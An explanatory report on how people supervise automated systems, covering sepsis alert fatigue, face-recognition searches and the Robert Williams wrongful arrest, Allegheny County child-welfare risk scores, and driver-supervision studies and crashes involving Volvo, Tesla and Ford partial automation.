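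Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too much work to separate useful alerts from useless ones, or they may stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. Sepsis alarms could cause both problems, particularly if the software keeps flagging the same patient. Wong and colleagues counted every 15-minute score above the threshold and found that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 of these scores to find one case of sepsis beginning within 12 hours.

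Junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they missed alerts or processed them only superficially. Some had seen patients miss doses or receive prescriptions for drugs they were allergic to. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on continuous monitoring, found that frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms, including some that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse. Most of this evidence concerns other kinds of alert, and interviews cannot show how many true sepsis alarms staff ignore. But *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital where an earlier sepsis tool produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. For the next model, the developers chose a threshold meant to avoid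 alert fatigue and accepted that it would catch 76% of cases instead of the 80% they had wanted.

That can be a good trade, because an alarm helps only if someone responds:

cases acted on = share of cases flagged × share of true alarms that staff act on

A hospital cannot choose a sepsis alarm's threshold from the model's accuracy alone, because the number of cases acted on also depends on how often staff respond. In a hypothetical example, a sensitive alarm flags 80% of sepsis cases, but staff act on only half of those alarms, so it leads to action in 40% of cases. A less sensitive alarm flags 60% of cases, and staff act on 80% of those alarms, so it leads to action in 48% of cases.

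Clinicians at five hospitals using the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) evaluated 89% of its sepsis alerts and confirmed 38%, according to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022). *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours. The researchers did not randomize response times, so some of that difference may reflect which patients got a quick response or how busy the ward was.

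Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for a period such as eight hours after the first. In their analysis this greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. Silencing could also create a new hazard. If a nurse correctly dismisses an alert at noon and the patient develops sepsis at four, the software would stay silent until eight, and staff who have come to depend on it may take the silence as reassurance. A safer design would alert staff again during the silent period if the patient's score rose markedly.

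## Analysts using face-recognition matches and child-welfare risk scores

Police trying to identify a face and child-welfare workers screening hotline calls both use software to help decide whom to investigate. In one American county, hotline workers often made good decisions despite seeing wrong scores, but police have arrested innocent people after face-recognition searches that may have worked as designed. Much of the difference comes from what other evidence people had and whether they used it.

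### Why a search returns faces even when the person is missing

Face-recognition software converts a photo of an unknown person into a set of numbers describing the face. It compares these with the numbers for each photo in a database and lists the most similar faces in order. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore et al., 2026) reports that SARI, the system Italian police use, always returns 50 candidates from a database of more than 10 million photos and never declares a match. It returns 50 candidates even if the person sought is not in the database.

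The first candidate on a list is therefore the right person only if two conditions hold:

share of searches with the right person first = *g* × *r*

Here *g* is the share of searches in which the person being searched for is in the database, and *r* is the share of those searches in which the software ranks that person first. If *r* is 95% and *g* is 50%, the first candidate is the wrong person in more than half of searches. An accuracy test that uses only people in the database measures only *r*.

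Larger databases also contain closer look-alikes. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) searched police photos of Black men for the face most similar to a probe photo, leaving out other photos of the same man (*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*). On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity of this closest face was 0.18 in a database of 500 photos, 0.25 with 5,000 photos and 0.41 with 24,000.

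*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect when the person sought is not in the database. When the database has several photos of the top-ranked candidate, the others should also rank near the top if that candidate is the person in the probe image. If they rank much lower, the candidate is probably a look-alike.

### Examiners' errors with candidate lists

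A human examiner usually decides whether to forward any of the software's candidate matches. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues tested Australian passport staff on lists of eight faces that commercial software had selected from more than a million passport photos. Half the lists included an earlier photo of the person being searched for. Participants had 18 seconds to pick it out or decide that it was absent.

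Passport officers who checked lists of face-recognition matches in their daily work were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for untrained people and 69.1% for seven specialist examiners. The specialists chose fewer wrong faces than the others but were about as likely to say that the right person was absent. Years in the job did not predict accuracy.

The software in this experiment is now old, but better software may not make the examiner's job easier. Argueta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Clothier and colleagues in which newer algorithms produced lists with more convincing look-alikes, and people made more errors whether or not the right person was on the list. *Humans and Algorithms for Facial Recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) found that even experienced reviewers made more false identifications and fewer correct ones with lists of 100 faces than with shorter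 lists.

The best evidence on the effect of list order comes from fingerprint searches. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe an experiment in which Dror and colleagues shuffled search results before giving them to fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was. The same may be true of faces, but White and colleagues put the faces in random order and Naser and colleagues always put the most similar face first, so neither experiment tests this effect.

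In Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment, 149 members of the public compared face photos of two criminal suspects, each with photos of three presumably innocent candidates. In the two tasks, 74% and 57% of participants chose someone. Randomly assigned similarity scores changed how alike the faces seemed but did not change whom people chose. Randomly assigned biographical details had more effect. A candidate described as having committed similar crimes received 51% of the choices, compared with 23% for one described as a military veteran. The participants were untrained and most did badly on an attention check, so the effect may differ in size for professionals.

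Telling people to ignore similarity scores may not help. In Naser and colleagues' experiment with 180 untrained people, those who saw one face at a time chose someone from 24% of the lists that didn't include the right person when no scores were shown, and from 52% when scores were shown with an instruction to ignore them. The overall test for such a pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

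### Why a witness may not be an independent check

Police often show a witness a photo lineup of the examiner's candidate and five "fillers", people known to be innocent. Argueta and colleagues tested whether the size of the database affects the witness's choice. They had 104 students learn a man's face by sorting photos and then look for him in lineups of six. In some lineups he was absent, and the "suspect" was the look-alike that the software had ranked first.

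| Suspect in the lineup | Chose the suspect | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Look-alike from 500 photos | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Look-alike from 5,000 photos | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Look-alike from 24,000 photos | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

These figures give a rough idea of how much a witness's choice is worth as evidence:

weight of the choice = chance of choosing a guilty suspect / chance of choosing an innocent one

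The weight is 54.9 / 8.2, or about 6.7, with the smallest database and about 2.7 with the largest. If other evidence gives a suspect a 10% chance of guilt, the witness's choice raises this to about 43% in the first case but only 23% in the second. The software selected the suspect for looking like the culprit, so if it is wrong, the witness is likely to make the same mistake.

The lineups with the largest database involved only six men, and a few very close look-alikes could account for much of the increase. But police databases can be thousands of times larger than any in the experiment, so the effect could be greater in real cases.

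### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The surveillance video was poorly lit, and the thief wore a hat and never looked directly at the camera. In March 2019, the Michigan State Police ran a still from the video through face-recognition software. Argueta and colleagues report that the search covered about 49 million photos and returned 243 candidates, and that the examiner chose the ninth. It was a photo of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft.

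The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams in a lawsuit, has published the examiner's sworn testimony (ACLU, 2023). The examiner said that a search of the state's photos returns either 243 candidates or none. With a clear probe photo, the right person is usually in the top 25, but with a poor one the examiner typically checks up to 150. The examiner called the result an investigative lead and objected when a lawyer said the search had "identified" Williams. The examiner writes a detailed report only on comparisons that produce leads, so a detective cannot see how many other faces came close.

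According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), a detective then put Williams's driver's license photo in a lineup and arranged for a Shinola security consultant to view it. The consultant had not been in the store during the theft and had only seen it on video. Police had told the consultant that the lead came from face recognition, and the consultant looked at a still from the video while choosing, with the detective standing a few feet away. The warrant request disclosed none of this, and the magistrate approved it.

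| Person | What the person relied on | New evidence about the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner | A still from the video and the software's candidates | None |
| Security consultant | The video, a still and six photos | None |
| Magistrate | The detective's warrant request | None |

Three people had apparently agreed that Williams was a plausible suspect, but all the evidence linking him to the theft came from the same poor-quality video. In January 2020, police arrested him in front of his wife and children and held him for about 30 hours.

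The complaint says the detective never checked where Williams was during the theft. Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit. It also says police had a license plate number linked to the thief through other thefts, and that the plate had no connection to Williams. The software matched his expired license photo but did not return his current one. If the database included both photos, the missing match was a warning sign of the kind Bhatta and colleagues later proposed using. The lawsuit ended in a settlement, so the claims about the detective remain allegations.

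The software may also have contributed. The complaint cites government tests in which algorithms from one of the search's two suppliers misidentified Black people far more often than white people. But the software could also have worked correctly. Williams could have been the ninth most similar face in the database, in which case the output was accurate and became hazardous when people treated similarity as identification.

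### US rules in 2025 and 2026

The Detroit police had no policy on face recognition when they investigated Williams, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Under the 2024 settlement, they may not arrest someone based only on a face-recognition result or on a lineup that directly follows one. They also need independent, reliable evidence before holding such a lineup, the ACLU of Michigan reports. The ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) requires an audit of arrests and warrants that followed face-recognition leads between 2017 and 2023.

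An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 has a similar rule on lineups. Argueta and colleagues note that no federal law addresses the issue. Requiring other evidence before the lineup is better than requiring it only before the arrest, because a rule that applies only before the arrest lets police count the witness's choice as the other evidence.

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to continue a lawsuit against a detective over a 2024 arrest, but did not decide whether his allegations are true. According to his complaint, the arrest happened even though the department's policy already treated face recognition only as a source of leads.

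CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (McConvey, 2026) describes a lawsuit that alleges North Dakota police relied on a match without corroborating evidence. These cases show that the problem continues, but calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches lead to arrests and how many wrongful arrests never become public.

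### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family. Since August 2016, workers have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates from public records how likely each child is to be removed from home or be the subject of another call. It converts these estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest. If a score for removal is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to send an investigator.

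For a time, a fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the tool showed some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions up to December 2017. They analysed 11,802 referrals, excluding those the law required workers to investigate. Most of the scores shown were correct or nearly correct.

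When a score was too low, workers largely avoided omission errors. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. For calls that should have had the mandatory label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score was displayed, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

Scores that were too high may have had more influence. Workers investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. Many of the mistaken labels were probably on calls whose correct scores were just below the cutoff, so we cannot tell how many of these investigations were unnecessary. Workers did take some account of the tool, since the share of calls they investigated among those that met the criteria for the label rose from 58% before its introduction to 71%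 afterwards.

The recalculated score is only a prediction, but the results of the investigations suggest that the workers' judgment was good. In the 11 to 15 band, investigators opened cases for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators may have used some of the same records as the tool, so this test is not fully independent.

### Where the call workers' other evidence came from

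Call workers heard the caller's account, which the tool did not use. They could also look up the family's history in the county's data system, which still had the correct values where the tool had wrongly read zeros. A worker who found the account and the history worrying could decide to investigate regardless of the score, even without realizing that it was wrong.

In the Williams case, police could also have checked independent evidence, including his whereabouts and the license plate number. They had plenty of time, since ten months passed between the search and the arrest. But the additional checks all relied on the same video. The consultant also knew how police had found their lead, which may have made a match seem more likely. It would have been better for someone who did not know about the match to investigate Williams's whereabouts.

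The call workers' advantage may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and that new workers who have always had a score may be less practised at reading the records. They add that if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

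## Experiments with drivers supervising partial automation

Partial driving automation (Level 2), such as Volvo's Pilot Assist or Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. The driver may have only three seconds to correct the car, whereas the Detroit police had ten months to check a face-recognition match before they arrested Robert Williams.

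If the system does not respond to something ahead, the driver has to see the danger, realize that the car will not deal with it, and then brake or steer. The second step does not exist in manual driving, and it is difficult because the driver cannot tell at first whether the car is about to brake. Doing nothing is also riskier for a driver than for a doctor who ignores a dosing recommendation, because whatever the car does takes effect unless the driver intervenes.

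In a simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards significantly later with hands-off automation than when driving manually, which left them less time before a collision. Most drivers acted proactively when driving manually.

### Drivers who hit an obstacle they were looking at

For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues ran three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve developing automation. Each driver spent 30 minutes supervising a car that followed a lead car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph), keeping its lane and distance almost perfectly. The lead car then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. Drivers could glimpse the obstacle from a curve 14 seconds before they reached it, but the lead car then hid it until about three seconds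 before impact.

In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise and no reminders. More than a third looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the car braked by itself.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle. It reminded drivers to watch the road if they looked away for too long, and reminded some of them to keep their hands on the wheel.

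| Drivers | Preparation | Reminders | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | 5 (31%) |
| 30 | Training on the car's limitations | Eyes on the road | 7 (23%) |
| 30 | Training on the car's limitations | Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel | 9 (30%) |

The reminders improved attention. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, drivers with reminders looked at the road 93% of the time on average, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle (28%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 39%). The differences between the groups were not significant. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the last group had their hands on the wheel.

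According to Victor and colleagues, the drivers who crashed saw the obstacle but expected the car to handle it, and realized too late that it would not. On a seven-point scale, these drivers rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. One driver trusted the car because it "had acted error-free during the drive thus far". The training had warned drivers that the car did not detect objects on the road, but some seem to have given more weight to half an hour of smooth driving. The pilots in the false-fire trial also knew the right rule but did not follow it.

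Experiencing one failure of the automation did not ensure that drivers intervened the next time they needed to. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of the 16 drivers did not steer it back. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit a garbage bag.

The evidence for this explanation has some weaknesses. Drivers rated their trust after the drive, so those who had just crashed may have reported high trust to account for it. Attention also seems to have mattered. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of the others, although all five drivers who crashed in the second experiment looked ahead throughout that time. No group drove manually, so we do not know how many drivers would have hit the obstacle without automation.

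The crash rate on real roads could be lower, because some drivers thought that hitting the obstacle on a test track would not be dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. It could also be higher, because these drivers had only 30 minutes to build up trust, while owners have months.

### Warnings and the time they leave

A clear warning may prevent these crashes. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that none of the drivers crashed in the same kind of event when the car had first issued a takeover request, a signal to resume control. One of the underlying experiments, *It's about time!* (2022), compared requests made 18 seconds and 9 seconds before a possible collision.

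Drivers who have been doing something else usually take three to six seconds on average to switch off the automation after a request. At 70 mph, a car covers 31.3 metres a second, so it travels between 94 and 188 metres in that time. The driver may still have to stop. If the driver brakes hard in a straight line, the time available before braking must begin is:

time available = *T* − *v* / (2*a*)

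Here *T* is the time from the driver's first sign of trouble to impact if the car keeps its current speed, *v* is that speed and *a* is the deceleration under braking. On a dry road, *a* might be 7 metres per second squared. At 70 mph the car then needs about 70 metres to stop, and the second term is 2.2 seconds.

| First sign of trouble | Distance to a stationary obstacle | Time available before braking must begin |
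|---|---|---|
| Request 18 seconds before impact | 563 metres | 15.8 seconds |
| Request 9 seconds before impact | 282 metres | 6.8 seconds |
| Obstacle appears 3 seconds before impact, no request | 94 metres | 0.8 seconds |

A driver who takes six seconds to respond can stop in time after either request, but with little margin after the later one. With no request and three seconds' notice, even a driver who responds in one second will hit the obstacle unless there is room to steer around it. The test-track drivers drove more slowly and had about 1.6 seconds to start braking.

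A silent failure can cost the driver time to react even when the obstacle is visible from far away. Suppose that a car normally brakes gently for stopped traffic, at 3 metres per second squared. At 70 mph it would have to start braking about 5.2 seconds before impact. Until then, a driver who sees stopped traffic cannot tell from the car's behavior that anything is wrong. A driver who waits to see whether the car brakes then has about three seconds left to start braking hard. Some systems do not brake for stationary vehicles at highway speeds, and a driver who does not know this may keep waiting for the car to brake.

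In Pipkorn's comparison, the drivers who received requests were using a system that took full responsibility until it handed control back, so they had a clear signal that avoiding the obstacle was now their job. The drivers who crashed had shared the task with the car all along. Because the groups differed in both the warning and the division of responsibility, we cannot tell how much each contributed, and the result does not prove that a warning alone would make supervision safe.

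Taking over also involves more than switching off the automation. Pipkorn found that for up to 15 seconds after a request to take over, drivers looked at the road less than in manual driving, partly because they glanced at the instruments. At 70 mph, a car covers 469 metres in 15 seconds. However, the thesis did not confirm the severe delays that simulator studies had reported after automated driving, so simulator results such as those on hands-off driving may exaggerate the problem.

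Drivers can sometimes anticipate a failure without being warned. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify predictable failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner for these than for unpredictable ones. Anticipation helps only with limitations that drivers know about and can recognize on the road, and the trained drivers on the Volvo test track showed that knowing about a limitation is not always enough.

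### How attention changes over weeks of use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US insurers, studied people who drove for a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. According to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. By then they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

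A later study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, found that drivers were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using Pilot Assist than while driving unassisted. Some drivers became more distracted over the month, while others were distracted from the beginning. One group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system. IIHS could not determine whether changes in the software caused the differences between the groups.

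These studies observed people on their ordinary journeys, so they avoid the artificial setting of a test track. They do not show that automation caused all of the extra distraction, because drivers choose when to switch it on and may do so on easy roads or when they already want to use their phones. But the hazard depends on whether the driver is distracted while the system is on, whatever the reason.

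A separate IIHS study followed 14 people new to partial automation who drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. According to Fast Company Middle East, they drove over 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. The warnings escalated if a driver did not respond, and 16 ended with the car locking the driver out of Autopilot.

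Quartz reports that first reminders rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a reminder stopped. They seem to have learned how much the system would allow. A manufacturer that tracked only escalations would see an improvement, even though drivers were triggering more reminders.

About half of the reminders came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. The system could therefore remind an attentive driver and accept a nudge from one who was reading a phone. IIHS President David Harkey said that if you train people to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel, they will do exactly that. The percentages are rough because the study covered only 14 drivers and one model of car, and they may not apply to systems that track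 the driver's eyes. But more than a quarter of the drivers on the Volvo test track crashed even though the reminders there did respond to drivers' eyes.

### Whether partial automation lowers crash rates

Less attention does not necessarily mean more crashes. A system that keeps a steady distance from the car in front may prevent some crashes that a tired driver would have had, and these could outweigh the crashes that inattention causes. Insurance data can show the overall effect, and in 2024 IIHS and the Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organization that analyses insurance claims, reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Cars with partial automation usually also have automatic emergency braking, which helps prevent crashes whether or not the automation is on, so a fair comparison has to separate their effects.

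Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, known as FSD, can also drive on city streets but is still partial automation. Tesla says FSD is ten times safer than human drivers, and senators have asked for proof, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026).

A simple comparison of crashes per mile can be misleading. Suppose that people have one crash per million miles on highways and four on city streets, and that a partial automation system makes no difference on either. If they use it for 90% highway driving, the crash rate with the system is:

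0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 per million miles

If only 30% of their manual driving is on highways, the rate without it is:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 per million miles

The system would appear to cut crashes by more than half even though it had no effect. Differences in weather, car age and drivers can distort the comparison in the same way. The "system" rate also leaves out every crash that the driver prevented by taking over, so it measures the car and driver together and cannot show how safe the software would be alone.

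Researchers also need reliable records of whether the driver or the software was in control. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but federal investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).

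### Tesla crashes in fog and glare

In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) was driving in poor visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it added a system to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the warning system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

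A warning about poor camera visibility helps the driver judge how much to trust the car. Without one, the driver may not notice that the software is detecting the road less accurately, because the steering can stay smooth and the screen can look normal. Similarly, a language model's output is just as fluent when it is a guess. An alert immediately before a crash helps little, because a driver at 70 mph has to begin braking more than two seconds before impact.

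Drivers can see fog and glare for themselves, but they cannot see what the cameras see. Low sun might dazzle a camera more than it dazzles the driver, and a driver whose car drove well through light mist yesterday has a reason to trust it in thicker fog today. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were impairing FSD or that they were responsible for intervening.

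Tesla's publicity may have added to the confusion. The letter lists 15 public statements for Tesla to justify, including a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a post saying FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The letter does not establish that any of the nine drivers had seen such statements, and some of the posts were written after the fatal crash in November 2023.

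Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is concerned that the updated system also fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know which cars had the update.

NHTSA also wants to know why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. Tesla may have had a sensible reason, such as avoiding alarm fatigue, but a driver who is looking at the road, as the system requires, can easily miss a silent message on the screen. The regulator has asked for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognize that they needed to intervene.

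We cannot estimate from nine crashes how often FSD fails in fog, because we do not know how many miles it has driven in fog or how often drivers took over in time. There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the regulator believes this could have led to under-reporting.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA is examining six more incidents that may be related. Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12. No recall had been reported by early December 2026.

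## Two fatal crashes with Ford's hands-free driving system

In early 2024, two drivers using Ford's BlueCruise hit stopped vehicles at more than 70 mph. The crashes happened eight days apart and killed three people. BlueCruise is a partial driving automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways, as long as they keep watching the road. Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es, and neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered before impact.

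The crashes are useful to study because the cars recorded where the drivers were looking and, in one case, what the sensors detected. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal fault, published its findings in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

### San Antonio

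On the evening of February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10, following the central screen's directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane. The Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, about 5 mph over the speed limit, and the Honda's driver died.

The road was straight, dry and lit. At least some of the Honda's lights were probably on, and an attentive driver could have seen it from 1,300 feet away, which the Ford would have taken about 12 seconds to cover. A driver ahead of the Ford had narrowly avoided the Honda by changing lanes. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

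Police found no sign that the Ford's driver had been drinking. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the level at which Texas presumes intoxication. Intoxication may be why the Honda had stopped, but the NTSB could not establish the reason.

### Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a Ford traveling at 72.4 mph hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Elantra's driver had stopped in the left lane to help the driver of a Toyota Prius that had broken down there. Another car had swerved around them before the Ford hit the Elantra. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

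The Ford's 23-year-old driver had been drinking. NTSB used a hospital test to estimate that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A later blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis.

On a clear road, the Elantra would have been visible for about five seconds at her speed and nearly eight seconds at 45 mph. The swerving car may have hidden it for part of that time, as the lead car hid the obstacle in the Volvo test-track experiments. The Ford stored only two seconds of sensor data from before the crash, so we cannot tell when the view cleared.

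### Why the cars did not brake

Three systems in each car could have responded to a stopped vehicle. Adaptive cruise control, which is part of BlueCruise, keeps a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. Automatic emergency braking brakes hard if a collision is imminent, and forward collision warning alerts the driver.

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary if the sensors have never detected it moving, so the rule applies to a car that stopped before it came into range, but not to one that brakes to a halt while the Ford is following it.

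Ford's reason was the risk of false detections. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up signs, overpasses and bridge supports, and software can mistake these for stopped vehicles. Sudden braking for an overpass, which engineers call phantom braking, endangers the traffic behind the car.

The problem gets worse with speed because the software has to judge objects from further away. A car braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 141 metres to stop from 65 mph and 186 metres from 74.7 mph. Ford told investigators that the chance of picking out the wrong object grows at longer distances.

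Emergency braking can start later because it brakes harder, but it requires a more certain detection. The software combines camera and radar data and rates its confidence in a detection from 0 to 5, and only a 5 triggers the brakes. The table shows what the Philadelphia car recorded.

| Time before impact | Vehicle detected ahead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | Moving, 71 metres away | 0 |
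| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | None | 0 |
| 0.4 seconds | Stationary, 15 metres away | 0 |
| 0.2 seconds | Stationary, 8 metres away | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably the car that had swerved. The stationary one was the Elantra, and the NTSB thinks only the radar detected it, since the camera system never registered a threat. By then, full braking would have slowed the Ford by only about 10 mph. A collision warning required less certainty than braking, and the system requested one in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash. The car did not record whether the alert sounded, but it would have been too late to help.

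The San Antonio car's emergency braking was also switched on but never activated. The unit that should have stored the car's sensor data recorded nothing about the crash, so we do not know whether the sensors detected the Honda.

The NTSB did not find that the 65 mph rule caused either crash. Even without the rule, the cruise control slows only if the software classifies a detected object as a hazard. In Philadelphia, the software detected the Elantra so late, and with so little confidence, that the cruise control would probably not have slowed in time. But at the speeds both cars were traveling, the rule would have kept the cruise control from slowing even for a stopped vehicle that the sensors had clearly detected.

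The report does not identify which parts of the cars' perception were learned from data and which parts engineers programmed, so we cannot tell whether a learned model missed the Elantra. But the 65 mph cutoff was a deliberate design choice, and a better model for recognizing vehicles would not change the cruise control's response above that speed unless Ford also changed the cutoff.

### What the owner's manual left out

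Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. The company therefore knew that the system could miss such a vehicle and relied on the driver to respond.

The owner's manual warned that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system" and that drivers must keep their eyes on the road. It did not mention the 65 mph limit. It stated that emergency braking could detect stationary vehicles at speeds up to the car's maximum, but cautioned that it might not work well at night on vehicles without tail lights. A careful reader could reasonably have expected the car to brake for a stopped vehicle with its lights on.

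Everyday driving could encourage the same belief. The car slows for moving traffic at any speed, but it can slow for vehicles that were already stationary only below 65 mph. A driver who speeds up from 60 to 70 mph may not find out that the car has lost this ability until a stopped vehicle appears ahead.

Stating the limit in the manual would be easy, and drivers cannot plan for a limit they don't know about. But this alone would probably not prevent many crashes, as the trained drivers on the Volvo test track showed.

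### Balancing missed vehicles against needless braking

How certain the software should be before it brakes depends partly on how often the driver will catch a miss. Suppose that the software gives a probability *p* that an object ahead is a stopped vehicle. Braking for a false detection has a cost *F*, and a crash has a cost *M*. If drivers avoid a share *d* of the crashes that would follow when the car fails to brake, then braking is the better choice when *p* is above:

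threshold = *F* / (*F* + (1 − *d*) × *M*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a crash is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. If drivers catch 99% of the hazards the system misses, the car should brake only when the estimated probability that it needs to stop is at least 50%. If drivers catch 72%, as on the Volvo test track, that threshold falls to about 3%.

The costs are invented, and the track result may not carry over to highways at night. But a manufacturer that accepts more misses to avoid phantom braking is relying on some value of *d*, whether or not it has measured one. *d* can also change with the design. Drivers have less reason to stay alert in a car that rarely brakes for no reason, but frequent phantom braking may annoy them into switching emergency braking off. Ford let drivers switch it off even while using BlueCruise, although it came back on the next time they started the car.

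Safety tests at the time did not measure how the cars handled this trade-off at highway speed. The Mach-E did well in tests with a stopped vehicle, but the US government's new-car programme ran those tests at no more than 25 mph for emergency braking and 45 mph for collision warnings. Euro NCAP, the European equivalent, went up to about 50 mph.

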